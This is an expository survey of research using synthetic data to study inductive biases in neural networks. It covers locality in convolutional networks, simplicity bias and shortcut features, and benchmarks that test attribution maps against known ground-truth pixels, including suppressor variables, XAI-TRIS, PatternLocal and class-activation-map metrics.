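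They prove that gradient descent can train a convolutional network to solve this problem in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *n*, and the same proof works for a locally connected network. A fully connected network of similar size barely starts to learn because its first gradients are extremely small. Its initialisation doesn't favour groups of neighbouring values over other groups. For *n* = 1,000 and groups of ten values, only 991 of the about 3 × 10²³ possible groups consist of neighbours.

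This result concerns computing time rather than the number of examples, because even with unlimited data, a fully connected network would fail to learn the task unless it were enormously larger. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that locality is the main reason convolutional networks succeed. In the Dynamic Signal Distribution, however, the signal moves, and weight sharing also greatly reduces the number of examples needed, so the relative importance of locality and weight sharing depends on the task.

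### When fully connected networks develop local filters

*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that a fully connected network can still learn something like a convolution if it is trained on enough images with the right statistics.

Their generator starts with a 28 by 28 image of Gaussian noise in which nearby pixels have similar values. It then passes each pixel through a function that flattens out at high and low values, which sharpens the transitions between light and dark areas into edges. The two classes differ in the distance over which pixels remain correlated, 2.8 pixels for one and 5.6 for the other. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the images correctly.

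After training, about half of the hidden units had large weights only in one small area of the image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this with the inverse participation ratio,

Σ *w*ᵢ⁴ / (Σ *w*ᵢ²)²,

which is 1 if a single weight is nonzero and 1/784 if all 784 weights have the same size. The ratio rose during training for the localised units but stayed low for the others, whose weights formed wave patterns across the whole image. In further experiments, the localised units together covered the input and had similar weights in different places. In one dimension, these weights closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

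They then repeated the training on a control dataset of Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but all the units learned wave patterns and none became localised. The local filters therefore depended on statistical structure that pairwise correlations don't capture, which in the original dataset came from the edges. Natural images have such structure too.

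This is compatible with the rotation argument, which shows only that the network has no built-in bias toward the pixel layout before training. The network can still learn the layout from the training images. If someone applied the same rotation to all of them, plain gradient descent from a Gaussian start would produce filters rotated in the same way, which would no longer look local.

The result also doesn't show that fully connected networks can learn this structure from few examples. In the main experiment, the network received a new image at every training step. When Ingrosso and Goldt used a fixed training set, it contained 100,000 examples per input dimension, or ten million for signals of 100 points. In another experiment, which used a new 400-point signal at every step, the weights began to localise only after about 40,000 examples, compared with the 4,000 in MNIST-1D's default training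 set.

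## Which feature a network uses when several predict the label

If every circle in a training set is red and every square is blue, a network can learn to tell the classes apart by shape, by colour or by both. All three rules fit the training labels equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias. Researchers study this bias with datasets in which two features both predict the label during training but are no longer correlated at test time. They usually use "core feature" for the one that defines the classes and "shortcut" or "spurious feature" for an easier one that predicts the label only while the training pattern holds.

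### How to read reliance from test scores

Researchers commonly separate the features either by randomising one, for example by giving each test image a random colour, or by building a cue-conflict set, in which every image combines the shape of one class with the colour of the other. Conflict images have no correct answer, so the researcher chooses which feature to score them by.

The table shows four imaginary networks. In the third column the label follows shape, and in the fourth it follows colour.

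| Network's rule | Ordinary test images | Colour randomised | Shape randomised | Conflict, scored by shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Shape only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Follows shape in 60% of conflicts, colour in the rest | 100% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Answers "circle" only if the object is round and red | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

With two balanced classes, a randomised feature still matches the label in half of the images, so the randomised score is the average of the scores on ordinary and conflict images. A network that scores 50% on conflict images may not be guessing. The one in the last row gets that score by following a fixed rule that uses both features.

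Accuracy can also miss weak reliance on a feature. Suppose a network adds 10 points for red or subtracts 10 for blue, then adds 1 point for a circle or subtracts 1 for a square. Randomising the shape never changes its answer, although the total for a red object moves between 11 and 9. To detect this reliance on shape, researchers have to compare the network's raw scores.

### Slabs and joined images

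Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple rules. Researchers had often cited it as a reason large networks generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined "simple" precisely and described cases where the bias does harm.

In their main datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers with no image-like layout. In a linear coordinate, one class lies below −0.1 and the other above 0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a *k*-slab coordinate, the classes alternate over *k* intervals, and separating them takes *k* − 1 cuts. A feature is simpler if it needs fewer cuts. One dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly.

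Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the linear coordinate. Randomising it lowered their ranking score to between 0.49 and 0.51, where 1 means a network's outputs separate the classes perfectly and about 0.5 means they are unrelated to the label. Randomising all 249 of the more complex slab coordinates at once left the score at 1.00 and barely changed the raw outputs. The networks were able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the linear coordinate was removed.

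A smaller version of the data suggests why. The first coordinate equals the label, 1 or −1. The second, a three-slab, is 0 for one class and randomly 1 or −1 for the other, and the rest is noise. Multiplied by the label, the first coordinate averages 1, while the second averages 0 because its positive and negative values cancel. Early gradients therefore change the first coordinate's weights a lot and the second's very little. Shah and colleagues prove that after briefly training a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the first, linear coordinate are larger by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates.

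Each image in one dataset places an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, scored between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digits were randomized and 1.00 when the photographs were randomized, which suggests that they relied on the digits. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it was trained on the photographs alone.

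Networks can use the simpler feature even when another feature predicts the label more reliably. In another dataset, the linear coordinate was ambiguous for 10% of examples, which limits any rule using only that coordinate to 95% accuracy, while 7-slab coordinates still predicted every label. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% when the linear coordinate was randomised. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, so they probably memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a slab. Neither ensembling nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) made the networks use the slabs.

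### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked whether the preference already exists before training. Each of their images shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They generated 100 images of each of the 1,000 combinations. Each training set used seven values of each feature.

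Decoding tests what a network represents by freezing the network and training a linear classifier to identify shape, texture or colour from the activations of one layer. In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When two features predicted the label perfectly, training favoured them in the same order, colour over shape and shape over texture. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was harder to decode after training on matched shapes and colours than before training.

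A second experiment tested whether a network would favor an easy feature over a harder but more reliable one. Each input had 32 binary values. Half of them carried an easy feature that a linear classifier can read, and the other half carried a hard one that depends on whether two values differ (the XOR function). A five-layer fully connected network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the hard one. The training set had 256 examples, so the result might not hold with more data.

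The ranking of shape above texture is specific to these images. In earlier work, networks trained on ImageNet photographs mostly classified objects by texture.

### Predictiveness and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a generator that separately controls a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. For example, a red circle may be easier to learn from than a blue square because its colour is a more reliable guide to the label (predictivity) or because it covers more pixels (availability).

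The program first draws a label *y* of 1 or −1 and two numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*_c for the core feature. Each number is *y* times a constant μ plus Gaussian noise, and its sign is the best guess of the label from that feature alone. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. The input is a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = αₛ*z*ₛ*w*ₛ + α_c*z*_c*w*_c,

where *w*ₛ and *w*_c are fixed random directions. Raising αₛ makes the shortcut larger in the input but no more informative.

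Some use of the shortcut is correct, because it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They gave both 900 inputs covering a grid of *z*ₛ and *z*_c values, and measured reliance on a scale from −1 (core only) to 1 (shortcut only). The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. For predictivities of 85% and 90%, and the correlation of 0.6 they used between the two noise terms, the optimal classifier weights *z*_c about 2.5 times as heavily as *z*ₛ, so a network that weighted them equally would have a shortcut bias.

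When both features were 90% predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, it relied more on the more available feature even if that feature was less predictive. In one plotted example, the bias toward the more available feature was 0.53. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

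A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives the same contrast. In a linear network, the sensitivity to the two features doesn't depend on their scale, whereas a ReLU network's prediction is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. By this rule, a feature with 60% predictivity (μ = 0.25) outweighs one with 90% if its scale is a little over five times as large. The proof uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel and assumes little noise, so the factor of five is only a rough guide.

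The researchers then drew the two features as a circle and a square on a 224 by 224 pixel image, using each object's colour to represent the feature's value. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour was less predictive of the label. The same effect appeared in Waterbirds, a set of composite images with birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat.

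Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in data that is not synthetically generated. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts and found that it rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label. A high measured availability can therefore partly reflect predictivity.

### Whether a network still represents a feature it ignores

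Shah and colleagues showed that their networks' outputs didn't depend on the photographs. The hidden layers may still contain information about cars and trucks that the last layer gives almost no weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on images made by joining two others. The top half always showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed other digits, clothing or the same cars and trucks. When the top digit predicted every training label, ResNet-20 got 0% right on the worst group of test images, in which the halves disagreed. They then trained logistic regression on the output of the last convolutional layer, using images in which the halves were unrelated. For the digits and the clothing, this predicted the class of the bottom half with high accuracy, which shows that the network represented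 that feature well but did not use it.

The exception was the cars and trucks, which were much harder to decode when the digit above them predicted the label perfectly. If the digit was wrong in only 1% of the training images, though, accuracy came close to that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found a similar limit on another set of joined images. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, still well below the 87.75% reached by a network trained without the shortcut. Before retraining, the network could still tell broad categories such as vehicles and animals apart 96.83% of the time, so it had mostly lost the finer distinctions.

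In the XOR experiment, the loss was more complete. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and a nonlinear decoder did little better. They could still recover individual input values with about 80% accuracy, so the network kept some information about the inputs but not the combination of them that predicts the label.

Even an untrained network passes on a lot of information, so decoding colour from a trained network doesn't show that the network learned it during training. Researchers should also run the same decoder on an untrained copy. Kirichenko and colleagues checked against an additional baseline and concluded that their networks had learned something about the core feature.

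*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the joined images. It claims that networks generally do respond to the CIFAR half, based on the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis. This is compatible with the 2020 result, which concerned the networks' outputs.

### How the amount and order of data change the preference

Later work suggests that the feature a network uses depends more on how the features compare than on a fixed ranking. The 2020 experiments had suggested such a ranking, in which networks always use the simplest feature. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used joined images with shortcuts that were either easier or harder than the core feature. Accuracy on the core feature alone stayed above 98% with the harder shortcuts but fell to about 50% with the easier ones.

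Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preference also depends on the size of the training set. They treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost, the bits needed to describe it, and a cost per example, the bits needed to correct its predictions:

total cost = cost of the rule + *N* × cost per example,

where *N* is the number of training examples. The network should choose the rule with the lowest total. Suppose a colour rule costs 50 bits and is right 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits per example, while a digit rule costs 1,000 bits and is always right. Colour is cheaper up to about 2,000 examples, and the digit is cheaper after that. If colour is right only 80% of the time, the switch comes at about 1,300.

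Their test images were MNIST digits with a colour and a column of watermark pixels, both partly tied to the label. Networks did switch from the colour shortcut to digit shape as the training set grew. In a second set-up, more data made them switch from digit shape to another shortcut, the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but required the network to memorise many patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The test is not fully independent, because Marty and colleagues estimated the complexity of each rule from how quickly networks learn it.

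The ambiguous linear coordinate from 2020 would be a harder test of the theory. With 40,000 training examples, a rule based on that coordinate can only guess 4,000 of the labels, which take one bit each to encode. If a 7-slab rule takes fewer than 4,000 more bits to describe than a linear one, the theory predicts that the network should switch to the slab rule, but the network didn't switch.

The order of the training data also affects which feature a network uses. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) used generated images with four shapes and four textures, where shape was the label and texture usually matched it. The table shows how a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer answered when shape and texture conflicted, with the remainder in the last column.

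| Network and training | Answered by shape | Answered by texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 5.6% | 87.9% | 6.5% |
| Convolutional, random textures first | 81.2% | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.8% | 93.7% | 2.5% |
| Transformer, mixed structural images first | 64.3% | 12.8% | 22.9% |

On images where shape and texture matched, the convolutional network scored 89.4% after ordinary training and 87.7% when training began with random textures, a drop of only 1.7 percentage points. Degrading the early images without making texture less predictive helped less than randomizing the textures.

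Architecture seems to affect the size of the bias, though the evidence is mixed. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. Vision transformers relied on the shortcuts most, fully connected networks less, and convolutional networks least. Higher learning rates increased the reliance. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes the bias largely to architecture and ReLU units, and finds that it suits MNIST and CIFAR images extremely well but some other tasks poorly. On the slab data, however, replacing ReLU with tanh made no difference.

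### Cue conflict with stylised photographs

The best-known cue-conflict images are not drawn from scratch. A style-transfer program repaints a photograph of one object, such as a boat, with the texture of another, such as a chair. Researchers summarise the answers with a ratio, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

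The shape bias ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. The transformer in the last row of the table above has a shape bias of 83%, although it named the correct shape in only 64% of the images. A network that gave 5 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 90 that matched neither would have a shape bias of 50%, the same as a network that gave 50 shape answers and 50 texture answers.

Style transfer also separates the cues badly. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the second object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports the same problem and argues that a choice between shape and texture ignores colour and confuses how noticeable a cue is with how much a network depends on it. It proposes instead suppressing one feature at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy.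 A generator that draws shape and texture independently avoids the leaked outlines, but the shape-versus-texture ratio is just as incomplete on its images.

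## Testing attribution maps against pixels known to matter

Randomising a feature tests how much a network relies on it across a whole test set, whereas an attribution map scores the pixels of one image. Researchers can check the map against the ground-truth pixels of a generated image, but this is difficult because some pixels help the model even though they carry no information about the label.

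### Inputs that help without predicting the label

Suppose a model receives two inputs. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and the noise *n* is 0 or 2, all with equal probability:

*x*₁ = *y* + *n*, *x*₂ = *n*.

The second input, *x*₂, carries no information about the label *y* on its own. The first, *x*₁, is ambiguous when it equals 1, because that could be 1 + 0 or −1 + 2. Together they give the label exactly, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *y*, so the best weights are (1, −1). Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a suppressor variable. It is statistically unrelated to the label but improves prediction because the model can use it to subtract noise from *x*₁.

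The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, so *x*₂ gets a score as large as *x*₁'s. Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, adds up the gradients along the path from a blank input to the actual one. For a linear model with a blank input of zero, each input's score is its weight times its value. If *y* = 1 and *n* = 2, the scores are 3 and −2, so the suppressor gets 40% of the total absolute score.

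Haufe and colleagues proposed a different calculation in 2014, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, later built on. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, *x*₁ has a variance of 2, *x*₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The covariances with the output *x*₁ − *x*₂ are therefore

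2 − 1 = 1 for *x*₁, and 1 − 1 = 0 for *x*₂.

The result, (1, 0), is the activation pattern, which describes how the label shows up in the inputs. The weights are instead used to recover the label from the inputs.

Noise rarely cancels exactly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses an informative input and a suppressor whose noise terms have correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to −*c* *s*₁/*s*₂. If *c* = 0.8 and both standard deviations are 1, the weights are (1, −0.8), and using the suppressor raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. If *s*₂ is instead 0.1, the suppressor's weight is eight times as large in magnitude as the informative input's. Wilming and colleagues proved that most of the attribution methods they studied give the suppressor some importance.

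*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found this in simulations. As Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe the data, each 8 by 8 image contains two blobs on the left that carry the label and a second pair along the top that doesn't. The pairs overlap in the top left corner, so a model can use the blob in the top right to clean up the overlap. Many methods marked such suppressors as important, including three of the best known:

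- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input
- SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which passes the output score back through the layers

### The XAI-TRIS images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to tasks that a linear classifier can't solve. Their images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, in the form of a T or an L. In most tasks the program adds the shape to a background:

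*x* = α *R*(*H a*) + (1 − α) *G* η.

Here *a* is 1 inside the shape and 0 elsewhere, and η is noise. *H* blurs the edges of the shape, *R* moves and rotates it in one of the tasks, and *G* smooths the noise in one version of the background. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the signal. In one task the program multiplies instead:

*x* = (1 − α *R*(*H a*)) · *G* η,

so the shape changes only the contrast of the noise.

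| Task | How the classes differ |
|---|---|
| Fixed position | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes and positions, multiplied with the background |
| Moved and rotated | A smaller T or L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, either with the same sign (both added or both subtracted) or with opposite signs |

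Only the first task suits a linear classifier. In the XOR task, for example, the program adds each shape as often as it subtracts it within each class, so every pixel has the same average in both classes.

The ground-truth pixels are those inside the blurred shape. For the first two tasks, they include both positions, because an empty corner is as informative as a shape in the other corner.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel (white noise), smoothed noise, and grey photographs from ImageNet. The smoothed noise creates suppressors. Its filter has a width of 10 pixels, so by the formula given earlier, background values five pixels apart have a correlation of about 0.94. A pixel just outside the shape therefore contains nearly the same noise as one just inside it. These two pixels correspond to *x*₂ and *x*₁ in the example, and a network can subtract one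 from the other.

Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each of the 12 combinations of task and background, and used 90% of them for training. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every combination, and logistic regression on the fixed-position task. They applied 16 attribution methods to the correctly classified test images.

They also made maps in four ways that don't use the model. Two used edge filters, Sobel and Laplace. The Laplace filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, so it responds to sharp changes in brightness. The other two maps were random numbers and the image itself. An attribution method that can't beat these baselines hasn't been shown to extract anything from the network.

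### Two ways to score a map

Importance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on ground-truth pixels:

accuracy = (sum of scores on ground-truth pixels) / (sum of all scores).

The earth mover's distance also takes account of how far away the misplaced scores are. It treats the map as a pile of earth and calculates the least work needed to move it into an even layer over the ground-truth pixels. Clark and colleagues turn this into a score,

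1 − (work needed) / (largest distance between two pixels),

so that 1 is a perfect match. The eight-sample signal with a rise on samples 3 and 4 shows how the two measures differ.

| Where the map puts its score | Importance mass accuracy | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|
| All on sample 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 60% on sample 4, 40% on sample 5 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 60% on sample 4, 40% on sample 7 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
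| Evenly on all eight samples | 0.25 | 0.79 |

The first map is correct for a model that uses only sample 4. Its importance mass accuracy is perfect, but its earth mover's score is slightly below the maximum because nothing lies on sample 3. The last map contains no information, yet its earth mover's score is higher than the third map's. Its attribution scores on samples 0 to 3 move to sample 3 and the rest move to sample 4, an average distance of (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/8 = 1.5 samples, so the result is 1 − 1.5/7 = 0.79. For the third map, the average distance is 1.7 samples, which gives 0.76. Researchers therefore need the model-free baselines to interpret a value such as 0.8.

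### What the maps showed

The table gives the test accuracy of the two networks, which shows what the attribution methods had to explain.

| Task | White noise: fully connected / convolutional | Smoothed noise: fully connected / convolutional | α for white / smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 87.9% / 90.1% | 100.0% / 99.9% | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Multiplicative | 85.8% / 100.0% | 89.2% / 98.5% | 0.64 / 0.04 |
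| Moved and rotated | 88.9% / 100.0% | 99.5% / 100.0% | 0.575 / 0.375 |
| XOR | 99.9% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 0.1 / 0.1 |

For moved shapes on white noise, the convolutional network made no errors and the fully connected one scored 88.9%, as expected from their architectures. For shapes in fixed positions, accuracy rose from about 90% to 100% with smoothed noise, although the signal was weaker. This suggests that the networks used suppressors, presumably by estimating the noise under a shape from the pixels around it.

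The maps usually got worse with smoothed noise. Importance mass accuracy dropped most for moved shapes, where more of the score fell outside the tetromino. No method was best in every case. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the activation pattern to deep networks, did well when the shapes stayed in place but poorly when they moved.

For moved shapes on smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method, and it did so again in the XOR task. A background smoothed over 10 pixels has no sharp edges, so the outline of the tetromino is the only thing the filter can find. Because the filter would give the same map for any network, its success shows only that finding the object is enough to score well here.

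Two networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different maps. In the moved-shape task, the convolutional network's maps were clearly better than the fully connected network's, even with smoothed noise, when both networks classified nearly everything correctly.

Clark and colleagues tuned the signal strength, α, separately for each task and background until accuracy passed 80%, which weakens these comparisons. The values range from 0.02 to 0.64. The moved shapes needed a strong signal and stand out clearly, which helps the edge filters. Clark and colleagues advise caution about that task. The tuning also affects the comparison between backgrounds. For moved shapes, α fell from 0.575 on white noise to 0.375 on smoothed noise, so the maps could have got worse partly because the shapes were fainter.

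Gjølbye and colleagues made this comparison more cleanly by keeping α at 0.2 in the XOR task and gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise. The maps of every established method they compared got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew, which supports the original explanation.

A third test, in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026), reduced the correlations between pixels instead of adding them. It applied five transformations designed to do this to an 8 by 8 version of the images. On smoothed backgrounds, three of the transformations brought average map quality almost back to the level for white-noise backgrounds, though the benefit varied between attribution methods. The networks had to be retrained on the transformed images, so the better maps are for different networks from the ones trained on the original images.

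In the two-input problem, only partial regression removed the suppressor's weight. It replaces each input with the part that the other can't predict. In the example at the start of this section, it replaces *x*₁ with *x*₁ − *x*₂. The model no longer needs *x*₂, but only because the preprocessing has already subtracted it. On the images, partial regression was among the least effective of the five transformations.

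### Whether marking a suppressor is a mistake

The main objection to using XAI-TRIS to test attribution methods is that it may penalize maps that describe the model correctly. A model that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ uses *x*₂, because raising *x*₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, but the benchmark would penalize a map that gives *x*₂ a large score.

Other researchers define importance in a way that supports the objection. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) builds its ground truth from interventions, which change parts of the input and measure the effect on the prediction. By that definition, the suppressor matters. Although *cc-Shapley* (2026) is concerned with the misleading scores that suppressors receive, it points out that combinations of variables can contain information that none of them has alone. In the example, when *x*₁ is 1, the value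 of *x*₂ determines the label.

Clark and colleagues reply that people who look at a map often expect it to show features related to what the model predicts. They count a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or the generator builds in such an association. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and may also use a noise signal from an unaffected region. A doctor who sees both regions highlighted could conclude that both are involved in the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor in the real world can have no effect on the target, so a map that includes one is a poor guide to treatment.

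Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different questions. XAI-TRIS measures whether a map finds pixels related to the label, so a low score doesn't prove that the map misdescribes the network. Clark and colleagues concede that their benchmark might be too strict and lead someone to reject a method that suits its purpose. To test whether a map describes the network, researchers need to know what the network computes, for example by setting its weights by hand, as in *XAI-Units* (2025).

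The activation pattern can also be misleading. Suppose a poorly trained model ignores *x*₂ and has the weights (1, 0). Its output is *x*₁, which has a covariance of 2 with *x*₁ and 1 with *x*₂. The pattern is therefore (2, 1), which gives *x*₂ a substantial score even though it is unrelated to the label and the model never uses it. The pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero only if the model has subtracted the noise properly.

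The objection also assumes that the maps describe the model, and a study of watermarks on photographs casts doubt on that. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, since their ranking score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

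The maps hardly reflected this difference. With five attribution methods, pixels under a visible watermark got about twice the average score, whichever set the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that score. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training or appeared equally often on cats and dogs explained only 2% to 3%.

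The researchers also reversed the colour code, so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures contained the same information and the retrained networks performed about as well, but with two of the methods, the watermark lowered the score of its area instead of raising it. A map that depends on such a convention is hard to defend as a description of what the network learned.

Some of the score on the watermark may still be justified. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test images had them (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs. The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have shown whether the watermark pushed a network towards "dog". Even so, a user who saw the watermark highlighted could not have concluded that the network had learned to rely on it.

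### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to extend the activation pattern to nonlinear models. First, a method such as LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one image. PatternLocal then calculates the covariance of each input with the linear model's output across the training images, giving the most weight to those close to that image. Each input's new score is its covariance divided by the output's variance, with a small constant added to the variance for stability.

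Their example has two independent signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and noise *d*:

*x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d*, *x*₃ = *d*.

The label is the sign of *s*₁*s*₂, which a model can compute as the sign of (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃). The gradient of this product is (*s*₂, *s*₁, *s*₁ − *s*₂). For *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = −1 it is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor *x*₃ gets the largest score of the three. The covariance of *x*₃ with the linear model's output is the variance of *d* times

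*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ = −1 − 2 + 3 = 0.

The other two scores keep their values, apart from a common factor, and the corrected map is (−1, 2, 0).

This derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although PatternLocal is supposed to use only the neighbourhood of one example. If the neighbourhood is very narrow and equally wide in all directions, the inputs inside it are almost uncorrelated. The covariances are then proportional to the original weights, and the suppressor again receives a nonzero score. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the correlations but narrow enough for a linear model to fit.

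On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal was clearly better than the other methods in the XOR and moved-shape tasks, except for moved shapes on smoothed noise. There it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes did worse.

The comparison probably favours PatternLocal, which had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several gradient methods had none. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned these settings by measuring the earth mover's distance to the ground truth on validation images, then reported the same measure on test images. Nobody could tune a method this way on real photographs.

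They also tested brain scans with artificial lesions, where the task was to tell round lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels. The table shows the earth mover's distance, an error measure where lower is better, and the share of each map's score that fell on lesions.

| Method | Error, whole map | Share on lesions, whole map | Error, only scores above 0.9 | Share on lesions, only scores above 0.9 |
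|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1% | 0.102 | 17.3% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9% | 0.196 | 2.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% | 0.166 | 46.2% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4% | 0.185 | 0.0% |

For whole maps, PatternLocal was worse than Integrated Gradients and even the Laplace filter. It had the lowest error only after the researchers discarded every score of 0.9 or less. Even then, Integrated Gradients placed a much larger share of its attribution on the lesions, although that share varied greatly between images. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong, but the evidence does support that it improves on LIME. The Laplace filter's poor result at the 0.9 threshold suggests that its success on tetrominoes depended on their sharp edges.

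### Class activation maps

Ordinary photographs have no ground-truth pixels, so researchers usually judge a map by changing the image and measuring how the network responds. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) uses generated images to test these measures. It focuses mainly on class activation maps, which add up one layer's response grids, weighted by their importance for a class, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

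Some of the measures can easily give good scores to uninformative maps. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so confidence doesn't fall and the map gets a perfect score. ADCC is meant to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other measures, one that rewards small maps and one that checks whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. But in a test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well as real attribution maps on both Average Drop and ADCC.

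ROAD, an older measure, blurs away the highest-scoring pixels first and then, separately, the lowest-scoring ones, and compares the network's confidence in the two cases. It correctly gave the trivial maps low scores. But it uses only how the map ranks the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every value in a map, which makes faint areas much brighter, its ROAD score stayed at 0.71.

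They therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the combined measure and called the result ARCC. It is the harmonic mean of the three parts,

ARCC = 3 / (1/consistency + 1/compactness + 1/ROAD),

which is low if any part is low. Parts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give 0.25, while their ordinary average is 0.63. The eighth root lowered the ARCC score of the same map from 0.83 to 0.63.

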